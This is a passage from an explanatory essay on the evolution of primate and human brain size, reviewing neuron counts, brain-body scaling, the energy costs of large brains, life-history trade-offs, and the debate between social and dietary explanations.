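Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) used the fractionator on birds and found that the crow and parrot families have even more tightly packed neurons than primates. Birds lack a mammalian cortex, but their pallium, the region that includes the cortex in mammals, does similar work. The bird counts in the table are for the pallium.

| Animal | Brain mass (g) | Neurons in the cortex or pallium (billions) |
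|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 |
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 |
| Rhesus macaque | 93 | 1.7 |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 | 1.9 |
| Raven | 14 | 1.2 |

The whale's brain has 18 times the mass of a baboon's, but their cortices have similar numbers of neurons. The macaw's equivalent of a cortex has about as many neurons as the macaque's cortex, though its brain has less than a quarter of the mass. Primate brains are therefore densely packed with neurons compared with those of other mammals, but not compared with those of every animal. Unlike the brains of parrots and crows, they are also large.

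The number of neurons in the whole brain is no better a guide to intelligence than its mass. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but the minke whale has 17 and the African elephant about 45. The elephant's cerebellum has about 250 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as the whole human brain. Herculano-Houzel's group suspects that the extra neurons help control the trunk. Researchers who link neuron number to intelligence therefore usually count only neurons in the cortex or pallium.

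### Which measure tracks ability

In 2007 Deaner and colleagues tested whether several measures of the brain predicted primates' scores on their scale of laboratory performance. Overall brain size did, but measures that corrected for body size did not, according to *Bigger is smarter* (2007), a press report on the study. Overall brain size also predicted performance as well as the size of the neocortex did, although many researchers had expected the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, to matter more.

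In a release from Grand Valley State University, Deaner said that the data covered too few species to settle whether brain size should be corrected for body size. He thought some correction was probably necessary because a larger body gives the brain more routine work. Men, for example, have larger brains than women on average, but there is no consistent difference in IQ.

In *A farewell to EQ* (2021), Carel van Schaik and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to work out how much to correct brain size for body size. The usual measure, the encephalization quotient (EQ), takes its correction from a line through many species. They instead compared males and females in primates whose males are much larger. If the sexes are equally intelligent, the difference between their brains shows how much extra brain a larger body needs. They found that brain size rose with body size to the power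 of about 0.27. At that rate, a body twice as large needs a brain about 21% larger, whereas an exponent of 0.75 would mean 68%. EQ therefore makes large species such as gorillas look less intelligent than they are, and the new measure fitted the results of cognitive tests better.

In primates, brain mass and neuron number rise almost together, so Deaner's result is what one would expect if intelligence depended on cortical neurons. This also means that a comparison among primates can hardly separate the effects of brain mass and neuron number. *Evolution of the brain and intelligence in primates* (2012) concludes that differences between primates correlate best with the number of cortical neurons and their connections, together with the brain's processing speed. Absolute brain size predicted self-control in a large comparison of primates, but among 39 species of carnivores, relative brain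 size predicted success in solving problems, according to *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*. That review still describes the link between brain size and cognitive ability as highly controversial.

A correlation between brain size and test scores could also arise because larger brains are better at something else. Brains also regulate the body, process what the senses pick up, and control movement. In *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026) examined these three functions together with cognition in primates, allowing for shared ancestry. Brain size predicted all four. The relationship was strongest for regulation of the body, measured by body size, and somewhat weaker for sensory, motor and cognitive performance. In a model of the likely direction of cause, where body size affects brain size and brain size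 affects the other three, brain size predicted those three about equally well.

Song and colleagues were partly responding to a challenge from research on fish. *A fishy perspective on the social brain hypothesis* (Bshary and Triki, 2025) argues that fish show advanced cognitive abilities with much smaller brains, and that mammals and birds probably need larger ones because of their complex senses and movements. Song and colleagues reject the argument that the link between brain size and cognition in primates is spurious, but their results partly support the fish researchers' argument. Cognition in primates evolved closely with sensory and motor abilities, so a larger brain is evidence of those abilities as well as of higher intelligence.

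*Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* reports that primates that handle objects in more complex ways tend to have larger brains and score higher on cognitive tests. To open a nut, a capuchin has to see it well, grip it precisely and plan a sequence of actions, and it is not obvious which of these abilities should count as intelligence. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* argues that brains are not divided into cognitive and non-cognitive parts, because every behaviour depends on networks that run across many regions. If that is right, researchers cannot settle this question by measuring only the "cognitive" part of the brain.

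### A curve instead of a line

Relative brain size has a further problem, which lies in the power law itself. On logarithmic scales a power law is a straight line, and its slope is the exponent b. Biologists have argued for a century about the right slope. Some expected 0.67, because the surface of a body grows in that proportion to its mass, and others 0.75, because energy use does. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, asked whether the relation is a straight line at all. They collected brain and body masses for 1,504 species of mammals and found that a curve fitted better:

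log(brain) = a + b × log(body) − 0.019 × [log(body)]²

The last term lowers the slope by about 0.04 for every tenfold increase in body mass, so the slope is about 44% lower for the largest mammals than for the smallest.

A straight line of brain mass against body mass will be steeper for mice than for antelopes, even if all the animals lie on the same curve. Biologists who compare the two slopes may then look for a difference in how rodent and antelope brains evolve, and Venditti and colleagues think that this has happened repeatedly. Orders of mammals with larger bodies do have shallower slopes, and a single curve fitted the data much better than a separate line for each order. A straight line also predicts brains that are too heavy for very large animals, so these animals appear to have small brains for their size. Anyone who draws a conclusion from the slope in one group, as some writers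 on AI do from the steep slope in hominins, has to compare it with the slope of the curve at the same body size.

Slopes also tend to be lower among close relatives than among distant ones. A popular explanation was brain lag, the idea that bodies evolve quickly and brains take time to catch up. Venditti and colleagues consider this unnecessary, because the curve and the tendency of mammals to grow larger over time would together produce the same pattern. But *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) reanalysed older primate data and concluded that changes in body size do come first. It also found that primates fall into distinct grades, groups that have larger or smaller brains at the same body size. Venditti and colleagues had explained these grades by the curve too. Testing for lag against the curved relation would be a good way to decide between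 the two explanations.

Nobody knows why the relation curves. Venditti and colleagues added the animals' resting energy use to the model and, separately, the efficiency of the brain's wiring, but the curve remained. The relation also curves in birds, so the cause cannot be unique to mammals.

After allowing for the curve, the researchers found that, among mammals, only rodents, carnivores and primates showed a trend towards larger brains relative to their bodies. The trend was strongest in primates, where brain mass increased along more than 80% of the branches of the family tree and body mass along fewer than 65%. It has lasted for over 55 million years, so hominins came from a lineage whose brains had long been getting larger.

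On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size evolved at 23 times the mammalian background rate. This rate measures variance, and the typical amount of change increases with its square root, so relative brain size changed about five times as much on the human branch as on an average branch of the same length. The rate was also high on the branches leading to Temminck's mouse, a small African species (about 21 times the background), and to elephants (about 16 times). The human case is unusual because the rapid change added to a long primate trend in the same direction.

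### Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain?

Frederico Azevedo and colleagues, who counted the human brain's neurons in 2009, concluded that our brain is a scaled-up primate brain. This holds up well for the total number of neurons. The primate formula predicts 78 billion for a brain of 1,460 g, close to the actual 86 billion. The cortex fits less well. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues calculate from brain mass that a primate with a brain as heavy as ours should have 24.5 billion cortical neurons, and humans have a third fewer. The human cortex therefore doesn't have unusually many neurons for its size, so that can't be why people are more intelligent than other apes.

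Body size alone doesn't explain why humans have so many cortical neurons. *Scaling the human niche* (2025) says that humans have the most of any species in its data largely because they are large-bodied primates. But gorillas are larger than humans, and Herculano-Houzel's group estimates that they have 8 or 9 billion cortical neurons, about half the human number. The human brain has the number of neurons expected for its mass, but that mass is far greater than expected for an ape of our size. The formula relates the number of neurons in a primate's brain to the brain's size, but it doesn't explain why one lineage of apes evolved such a large brain.

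The claim also doesn't cover how brains are organised. Two brains with the same number of neurons could differ in which regions grew and how those regions connect, and there is good evidence that some of this changed in the human lineage.

Neuron counts are also an uncertain measure of computing power, because one neuron may do more than another. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues raise this doubt about the whale they studied. Its cortical neurons have fewer branches and fewer contact points for incoming signals than a giraffe's, and they contain a protein that may divert some of their energy into producing heat. Three billion whale neurons may therefore do less than the three billion in a baboon's cortex. Neurons are probably more alike among primates, so the counts are a better guide there. But even if human and chimpanzee cortical neurons do exactly the same work, humans have only about two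 and a half times as many, and no one has shown how much of the difference in ability this explains.

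## How primates pay for large brains

Neurons use energy even when an animal is resting. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, start from the finding that a brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons, at about 6 kilocalories (kcal) a day per billion. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would use 516 kcal a day. The formula relating brain mass to neuron number in primates predicts about 27 billion neurons for a chimpanzee, which would use about 160 kcal. A human brain therefore needs roughly 350 kcal a day more than a chimpanzee's.

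This figure is rough because the rate is an average over very different neurons. The cerebellum contains four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain but uses a far smaller share of its energy. Estimates from resting metabolism are lower. *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* (Isler and van Schaik, 2014) puts the brain's share of resting energy use at 20% to 25% in human adults, or 320 to 400 kcal for someone who uses 1,600 kcal a day at rest. In newborns the share is over 60%.

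An animal that runs short of food can put off breeding or lose muscle, but it can't cut its brain's energy supply without risking permanent damage. A species with a larger brain therefore needs enough food even in its worst months, not just on average over the year. Biologists have proposed several ways that primates, and humans in particular, could have met this demand.

### A smaller gut

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that humans could support a larger brain because their gut became smaller. Like the brain, the gut uses a lot of energy for its weight, and ours is smaller than expected for a primate of our size. According to their expensive-tissue hypothesis, a better diet allowed the gut to shrink, which freed energy for the brain. In their data on 18 species of monkeys and apes, those with larger brains tended to have smaller guts.

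The pattern disappeared in a larger sample. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, compared brain and organ masses in 100 species of mammals, including 23 primates. They left fat out of body mass, because a fat animal would otherwise seem to have small organs for its size. Neither the gut nor any other organ that uses a lot of energy was smaller in species with larger brains, but these species did tend to have less fat. Navarrete and colleagues suggest that storing fat and using intelligence to find food are alternative ways to survive a lean season.

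Experiments on fish show that a trade-off between brain and gut size can happen. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015) studied guppies bred for large or small brains. The large-brained fish had smaller guts, although they did not feed more eagerly or digest their food better. In *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014) found that larger brains went with smaller guts among wild cichlid fish in Lake Tanganyika.

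Humans could still be an exception among mammals. To check this, researchers would need detailed measurements of great apes' organs, which Isler and van Schaik say are lacking. *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* (Bezerra, Helle and colleagues, 2024) looked for a trade-off among living people instead. The researchers scanned 70 women and estimated how investment in the brain affected investment in muscle and organs such as the liver. The estimate was −0.41, in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.13 to 0.23, so there may be no effect. They also could not measure the gut, because it moves during a scan. There is currently little reason to think that shrinking guts freed the energy for large brains in primates generally, and no good test of whether they helped to do so in humans.

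### A larger energy budget

An animal could also fuel a larger brain by taking in more energy, without spending less elsewhere. Isler and van Schaik report that mammals with higher resting metabolism for their size tend to have larger brains. Among primates, differences in resting metabolism account for up to 35% of the variation in relative brain size. But the causation could run either way, as it could with fruit.

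Humans fit this pattern. Herman Pontzer and colleagues measured daily energy use in humans and the other great apes in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016). They gave them water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen, and calculated energy use from how quickly each left the body. After allowing for body size and activity, humans used about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. Much of the difference was in resting metabolism.

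An extra 400 kcal would cover the 350 kcal estimated above for the larger brain but leave little for anything else. With the lower estimates of the brain's energy use, some would also be left for having children more often than other apes do. Humans also had the most body fat of the species measured, so they combine the two defences against hunger that are usually alternatives in other mammals. These measurements reduce the need to explain the larger brain by a smaller gut. However, they come from living species, so they don't show when human metabolism rose or what our ancestors ate to support it.

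### Cooking

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel argue that an ape on a raw diet could not have supported a human brain. They used a primate's body mass and number of neurons to estimate how much energy it needs, then divided this by the energy that primates of that size get from an hour of feeding. A larger primate eats more per hour, but its needs rise faster than its intake, so it has to feed for longer. Apes seem unable to feed for much more than eight hours a day.

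A primate that feeds for eight hours a day could support at most about 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighed no more than 25 kg. A heavier primate could support fewer. This would explain why gorillas have much larger bodies than humans but much smaller brains. A primate with a human body and a human brain would have to feed for over nine hours a day. *Homo erectus* may have overcome this limit by cooking, because cooked food is softer and easier to digest and so provides more energy per hour of feeding.

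The calculation shows that early humans needed a better diet than living apes have, but not that they needed fire. Food that provided twice as much energy per hour would cut nine hours of feeding to four and a half, whether the improvement came from cooking, eating meat, or pounding roots with stones. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) reworks the calculation and finds that the number of neurons an animal can sustain depends much more on how efficiently it forages than on its body mass. The fossil record also shows brain volume rising steadily, with no change of pace when evidence of controlled fire appears.

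The same researchers found that mice got no more energy from cooked meat than from raw, but Rachel Carmody and colleagues had found in 2011 that mice did get more. Early fires may also have left no trace. Cooking probably helped humans support large brains once they had fire, but the evidence that cooking started the expansion of the brain is weak.

### Slow growth and long lives

A larger brain also takes time to grow, and the animal has to survive while it does. Under Isler and van Schaik's expensive brain hypothesis, animals can meet a large brain's energy needs by taking in more energy, growing more slowly or having fewer young. Guppies bred for large brains did have fewer offspring. According to innovations-report's *No need to shrink guts to have a larger brain*, ape mothers, who raise their young without help, can have only one every five to eight years.

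A rough sum shows when this is worthwhile. The average number of offspring that a newborn female will have is

offspring = S × L / b

where S is her chance of surviving to breed, L is the average length of her adult life in years, and b is the number of years between births. Suppose that S is 0.5, L is 20 and b is 5. She will have two offspring on average, which keeps the population steady. Now suppose that a larger brain delays maturity, so that S falls to 0.45, and lengthens the gap between births to six years. Her adult life has to last almost 27 years, a third longer than before, for her to do as well.

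An ape might manage this by avoiding accidents and finding food in droughts. A small animal that a hawk will probably catch within two years cannot, because intelligence does too little to delay its death. Isler and van Schaik call such an obstacle a filter. Another filter is a gut specialised for leaves, which makes it hard to increase energy intake. They call the opposite a booster, such as richer food, more efficient walking or help with raising young. In the invented example, if relatives helped to feed the young and the gap between births fell to four years, the larger-brained female would have 2.25 offspring without living any longer.

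Feeding by parents also solves a timing problem, since a young animal must supply its brain with energy before it has learned to use it. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (2023) describes a preliminary analysis of 18 wild primate species. In species with larger brains relative to body size, more of the young survived to breeding age, even though they took longer to reach it. The only likely explanation the researchers could think of was that parents fed and protected the young. The analysis was unpublished and the sample was small, but *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (2025) extends the argument to vertebrates in general.

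Humans depend on others for an unusually long time. *The tempo of human childhood* notes that human infants stop nursing at two or three years of age, whereas orangutans nurse for more than seven years. Chimpanzees and orangutans can feed themselves once they are weaned, but a three-year-old human's milk teeth can't cope with an adult diet, so other people must prepare the child's food. The mother can meanwhile have another baby, so humans have both slow-growing children and short gaps between births.

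It isn't clear whether larger brains evolved before longer lives and slower development. Hawkes (2023), in *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, argues that human ancestors began to live longer and mature more slowly for other reasons, and that larger brains followed because mammals that develop for longer grow larger brains. Comparisons between species can't easily settle the order because all these traits change together, and as Isler and van Schaik point out, the trait that researchers have measured most accurately will tend to look like the cause of the others.

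### Helpless infants and clever parents

Helpless young are a disadvantage of large brains, but Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, proposed that caring for them also made intelligence more valuable. An infant with a large head must be born early to fit through the birth canal, which makes it more helpless. Only intelligent parents can keep it alive, and intelligent parents have large brains, which their children inherit. Selection for large brains and selection for early birth could therefore reinforce each other in a runaway process.

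Their model has three parts. Head radius h grows with the number of months x since conception, towards an adult radius R:

h = R × e^(−37.1 × e^(−0.42x))

The chance of surviving birth falls as the head at birth approaches and passes 5.48 cm, a typical radius for a human newborn:

P(birth) = 1 / (1 + e^(h − 5.48))

After birth, a child runs a constant risk of dying until it matures M months later, and doubling its parents' intelligence I halves that risk:

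P(childhood) = e^(−0.4M / I)

A child matures when its head reaches 99% of its adult radius. If I is set equal to R, as in Piantadosi and Kidd's map of survival, multiplying the two probabilities gives these chances of reaching adulthood:

| Adult head radius | Born at 9 months | Born at 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 cm | 36% | 69% |
| 8.4 cm (typical human) | 52% | 6% |

Small-headed species do best with late births, and large-headed species with early ones. With a head radius of 10 cm and birth at eight months, 59% of young survive, but with a radius of 6 cm, no birth time raises survival above about 47%. A small-headed species evolving towards the human combination of a large head and early birth would have to pass through this intermediate size, where fewer of its young survive. Piantadosi and Kidd found a matching pattern when they simulated populations of 1,000 individuals for 100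 generations. Only populations that began with fairly large brains and early births evolved larger brains and even earlier births. The rest drifted towards small brains and late births.

The model therefore shows how a clever ape could become much cleverer, but not how it became clever enough for the process to start. Kidd conceded this limitation to Nautilus in 2016.

Piantadosi and Kidd compared the age at weaning in 23 non-human primate genera with scores on Deaner's scale of laboratory performance. Genera that wean later scored higher (rank correlation 0.62), and the relationship held after correcting for shared ancestry. When Piantadosi and Kidd added brain size, body size and similar measures to the analysis one at a time, weaning age still predicted intelligence in nearly every case, and the other measures usually did not improve the prediction.

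Weaning age is a doubtful measure of helplessness, however. *Impact of Carnivory on Human Development and Evolution* (Psouni, Janke and Garwicz, 2012) found that adult brain mass accounts for 75.5% of the variance in time to weaning across 67 species and genera of mammals. Late weaning may just be a sign of slow brain growth. If so, it could predict performance better than brain size does only because researchers measured it more accurately, as Isler and van Schaik's warning implies. But *The degree of altriciality and performance in a cognitive task* (2018) found a link between helplessness at birth and test performance using different cognitive data, so the association may be real.

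Humans also fit the model less well than expected. *Thank Your Intelligent Mother for Your Big Brain* (Dunsworth, 2016) points out that human pregnancy is long for a primate of our size and that human newborns have the largest brains of any primate. They seem premature because their brains are only about 30% of adult size, compared with 40% in chimpanzees. But a chimpanzee's head fits easily through the birth canal, so something other than the pelvis must limit its growth in the womb. Dunsworth thinks the limit may be energy, because a human mother gives birth at about the point where her metabolism can't rise any further to feed the fetus. If so, large-brained species would have helpless newborns even without a tight pelvis.

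The least tested assumption is that parental intelligence makes so much difference to a child's survival. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy told Nautilus that help from a mother's female relatives probably matters more. Another weakness is that every head in the model, large or small, reaches 99% of its adult size about 19.6 months after conception. Large brains therefore take no longer to grow, although slow growth is one of the main disadvantages of a large brain in real primates. Runaway selection of this kind is possible, but there is little direct evidence that it happened.

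### Bodies first, then brains

A large body might also help an animal fuel a large brain. An animal twice as heavy as another needs only about 68% more energy. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Robin Dunbar argues that primate bodies grew first and that this energy saving helped feed the larger brains that followed.

Dunbar compared pairs of living species to see whether they differed more or less in brain size than their difference in body size would predict. If brain size lags behind body size, the brain difference should be too small in pairs that separated recently and closer to the prediction in older pairs. Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn had found no such pattern in 1999. With newer dates for the splits, Dunbar found one, but time since the split explained only about 20% of the variation. In monkeys and apes, brains also kept growing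 beyond the size predicted from the body. Species in which this happened tended to eat more fruit than the species they were paired with, which suggests to Dunbar that they needed a richer diet to support the extra growth.

Dunbar reports a much tighter fit, explaining 89% of the variation, after sorting the pairs into five groups. This figure means little because the sorting grouped pairs that lay at similar distances from a sloping line, and points chosen this way tend to follow a slope even if the data are random. The evidence on diet is also thin. The overall correlation with fruit was 0.415 in about two dozen pairs, with a p-value of 0.022 on a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction and so makes significance easier to reach.

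The order of events is also uncertain. In Dunbar's causal analysis, larger groups favour larger brains, which then favour larger bodies to support them. This is hard to reconcile with bodies growing first, unless early body growth had a separate cause. Dunbar suggests it did, because a large body itself protects against predators and is easier to evolve than a large brain. Body growth can't fully explain brain growth in hominins, whose fossils show brains expanding rapidly from about 2.5 million years ago without a matching increase in body size.

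In this account, eating fruit permits a large brain by reducing the number of offspring an animal loses by having one, while living in a larger group favours it by increasing the number the animal gains. Dunbar and Shultz argue that extra food is not enough by itself. Farm animals illustrate this, because people feed and guard them, yet domestication has changed their bodies much more than their brains.

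Isler and van Schaik argue that almost any animal would gain from being cleverer, and that species differ mainly in whether they can meet the energy demands of a larger brain. If they are right, the conditions that let a species meet those demands could explain most of the variation in primate brain size, even though they do not by themselves favour larger brains.

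## Social life and foraging as selection pressures

A species that can feed a large brain will evolve one only if the extra neurons help its members leave more offspring. Biologists have mostly looked for that benefit in social life or foraging.

### Rivals, allies and fruit trees

According to the social brain hypothesis, the demands of group life drove the growth of primate brains. Living in a group protects primates from predators but makes them compete for the same food. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) describes how group life becomes harder as the group grows. A larger group has to travel further each day to feed everyone, and animals with different needs want to eat, rest and move at different times. Unless they manage these conflicts, the group splits up.

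An animal has to know a lot about the other members of its group to manage its relationships with them. A monkey that wants a rival's place in a fig tree needs to know whether the rival outranks it and whether the rival's allies are close enough to help. Sometimes it does better to hide its interest until the rival has left. The number of relationships also rises faster than the number of animals. A group of n animals contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten animals and 1,225 for fifty. The social brain hypothesis predicts that species in larger or more closely bonded groups will have larger brains, and especially a larger neocortex.

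The ecological intelligence hypothesis attributes the growth of primate brains to the demands of finding and extracting food. Leaves are easy to find in a tropical forest, but ripe fruit is available only in scattered trees and for short periods. In 1981 Katharine Milton compared spider monkeys, which eat mostly fruit, with howler monkeys, which eat more leaves. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the spider monkeys foraged over an area more than 25 times as large, and their brains were more than twice the size. A monkey that remembers where a tree stands and when it last fruited wastes less time on empty trees. Other versions of the hypothesis emphasize food that an animal has to extract, such as nuts in shells or grubs in wood. If the hypothesis is right, fruit-eaters and extractive foragers should have larger brains than leaf-eaters, even when they live in groups of the same size.

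### Group size against diet

In 1992 Robin Dunbar supported the social hypothesis with a regression across 36 primate genera. He used the neocortex ratio C, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain, and compared it with average group size N:

log₁₀ N = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀ C

This line explained 76% of the variation in group size. It is steep, so a neocortex ratio only 23% higher goes with groups twice as large. Alex DeCasien, an anthropologist who later challenged the hypothesis, recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that Dunbar's plots convinced her as a student. They showed that the ratio clearly rose with group size and had no relation to the share of fruit in the diet.

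The human ratio of 4.1 gives a predicted group of 148 people, the origin of "Dunbar's number". When Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the calculation in 2021 with methods that account for shared ancestry, their 95% intervals ran from 4 to 520 people with one method and from 2 to 336 with another. The data on other primates are therefore almost useless for estimating the natural size of human groups.

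DeCasien began to doubt the social brain hypothesis when she found that some researchers reported larger brains in monogamous primates and others in primates with many mates, yet both groups claimed their results supported it. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared more than 140 primate species, while earlier studies had used at most 43. They sorted the species into leaf-eaters, fruit-eaters, eaters of both, and omnivores that also eat animal protein, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). After they controlled for body size and shared ancestry, diet predicted brain size, but the social measures, including group size, social system and mating system, did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. They left humans out because our brains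 are so far from the general pattern.

Dunbar told Smithsonian Magazine that DeCasien's study had a serious flaw because it treated a constraint (diet) and a cause (social life) as competing explanations. DeCasien argued that fruit supplies energy and is also hard enough to find to make a larger brain worth having. Dunbar's other main objection was that she should have measured the neocortex instead of the whole brain.

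Later studies have not settled the matter. Powell, Isler and Barton (2017) found in two large data sets that brain size was related to ecological variables, such as diet and home range size, but hardly to group size. However, their detailed results differed between the data sets, even when they used the same species and variables. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) used a method that estimates the effects of adaptation and shared ancestry together, and concluded that both diet and sociality affect the evolution of primate brain size. In *Why big brains?*, every best-fitting model for primates included some measure of diet, and two measures of sociality were also linked to whole-brain size. Diet is therefore the more consistent predictor of brain size corrected for body size, but a social effect appears too often to dismiss.

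### Which brain measure, and which question

Shultz and Dunbar collected 44 published analyses and counted how often each kind of variable was significantly related to each measure of the brain.

| Brain measure | Social measures | Ecological measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex ratio | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Size of the neocortex or its parts | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Whole brain, uncorrected | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
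| Whole brain, corrected for body size | 7 of 15 | leaf-eating 6 of 7, home range 1 of 5 |

The counts help explain why Dunbar and DeCasien disagreed, since he used the neocortex ratio and she used whole-brain size corrected for body size. But the counts are weak evidence on the larger question, because many cells contain only a few studies, some studies used the same brains, and researchers often leave out nonsignificant results.

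Correcting for body size can make equally large brains look different. Suppose two monkeys have 100 g brains, but the leaf-eater weighs 8 kg and the fruit-eater 5 kg. The leaf-eater has a smaller relative brain size only because its body is larger, which may be because leaves take a big gut to digest. Shultz and Dunbar argue that including body size in a regression helps show what it takes to grow an unusually large brain, but that uncorrected size is a better guide to what the brain can do.

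Their own data don't fully support this. They gave each genus a score for complex behaviour, based on whether its members innovate, deceive, form coalitions and so on. The estimated effect of brain size on this score was 0.44 (standard error 0.11) without body size in the regression, and 0.45 (standard error 0.56) with it. The effect did not shrink, but its standard error became five times as large, because brain size and body size are so closely related that the regression could not separate their effects. The researchers report this as no association with relative brain size, but the data can't show whether there is one.

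Shultz and Dunbar then analysed the neocortex and the rest of the brain separately. Species in larger groups had a larger neocortex and, after accounting for neocortex size, a smaller rest of the brain. Fruit-eating species showed the opposite pattern. They conclude that the neocortex evolved with social life, while diet is related to the rest of the brain. They took their diet data from Powell and colleagues because they considered DeCasien's classification inconsistent, so the two sides also disagree about what some of these species eat.

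Other analytical choices also affect the results, including in other mammals. In *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans*, social carnivores had a larger cerebrum, the part of the brain that includes the cortex, but not a larger brain overall. Wartel and colleagues tested every combination of six common predictors of primate brain size and found that whether a predictor seemed important depended on which others were in the model. A researcher could therefore find support for almost any of the main hypotheses without making an obvious mistake.

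### What a correlation leaves open

Primates could have evolved larger brains because they had to find fruit, and the cleverer species could then have held larger groups together. Large-brained species would live in larger groups, as the social brain hypothesis predicts, even though group life had played no part in the growth of their brains. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) raise this objection to the whole method of comparing species in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*. They add that the human expansion happened once, in one lineage, and that whatever favoured larger brains in monkeys need not have favoured them in hominins.

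Shultz and Dunbar use the primate family tree to try to establish the order of events. Primates began to live in stable groups when they became active by day, whereas tool use and extractive foraging appear in only a few lineages, most of them recent. They infer that large brains first helped primates live together and later made them better foragers. This is a reasonable argument against tool use as the original cause of large brains, but a much weaker one against fruit foraging, because remembering where fruit trees are requires no tools and could be as old as group life.

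Leadbeater and Thornton describe a genetic study of 50 primates in which Teja and colleagues identified genes linked to both brain size and diet. Their causal analysis suggested that changes in diet quality led to stronger selection on genes that affect relative brain size. If so, diet changed first, but the brain might have grown either because the animals had more energy or because their new food was harder to find.

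Comparing populations of one species removes many differences that complicate comparisons between species. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (Ma, Bose and colleagues, 2025) reports that brains were 17% larger in the more social of two populations of a cichlid fish, although both fed at similar rates. With only two populations, any other difference between the sites could explain the result.

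### Modelling how a brain pays for itself

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) instead built a mathematical model of how a female grows, learns and reproduces, and looked for the conditions in which a human-sized brain would evolve.

At each age, the female has an energy budget that rises with her body size. Some of it maintains her existing tissues. She divides the rest between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the remainder of her body, and her genes determine the division at each age. The brain uses part of its energy to learn skills and remember them. Once she has stopped learning, her level of skill is

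skill = s × B × M / K

where M is the mass of her brain, B is the energy a kilogram of brain uses in a year, s is the share of it spent on skills, and K is the energy needed to remember one unit of skill for a year. The model measures skill in terabytes, a unit of stored information. With the values in González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, a 1.3 kg brain uses about 407 megajoules a year, of which half goes to skills. Remembering a terabyte takes 50 megajoules a year, so she can maintain about 4 terabytes. A 0.6 kg brain could maintain fewer than 2.

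In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a female uses her skills to get energy from four kinds of challenge, and she can use that energy to grow and to have more offspring. In an ecological challenge she works alone against the environment, for example to dig up a root. In a cooperative challenge she does this with a partner. She may also compete with another individual, or join a partner to compete with another pair. González-Forero and Gardner calculated which way of dividing energy over a lifetime would leave the most offspring for different mixtures of these challenges.

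In the model, the mix of challenges that came closest to producing the adult brain and body size of *Homo sapiens* was 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. These figures are shares of the challenges a female faces, not of the brain growth each factor caused. Cooperation actually makes brains smaller in the model, because she can rely on her partner's skills and save energy. The best fit for Neanderthals, whose brains were slightly larger, was 80% ecological and 20% cooperative challenges. Competition between individuals could start an arms race in brain size, but the resulting brains used too much energy for a human-sized brain and body to be stable.

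A hard environment was not enough for the brain to reach human size in the model either. A female who was already skilled also had to keep getting more energy as she became more skilled. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that this could happen if she could keep learning from knowledge that others had accumulated, but the model doesn't include cultural learning.

The researchers chose the mixture of challenges to make the model match adult brain and body size, so that match does not test the model. The pattern of growth is a better test. Humans grow the brain first and the body late, which McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, calls puzzling because it leaves children small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer. The model produces a long childhood and an adolescence at mostly the right ages. But the researchers set five of its 26 parameters by hand to fit human growth,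 and adjusted two others in the same way within limits set by data.

The social brain hypothesis also has little chance of succeeding in the model, because skills serve only to obtain energy and every female has the same chance of surviving each year. According to Shultz and Dunbar, real primates with good social relationships live longer and more of their young survive. An ape that avoids a fatal fight by reading her rivals well would gain nothing in the model. The result is good evidence that problems of getting food could have been enough to favour a human-sized brain, though it does little to show that social problems didn't matter.

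### Growth as a cause of larger brains

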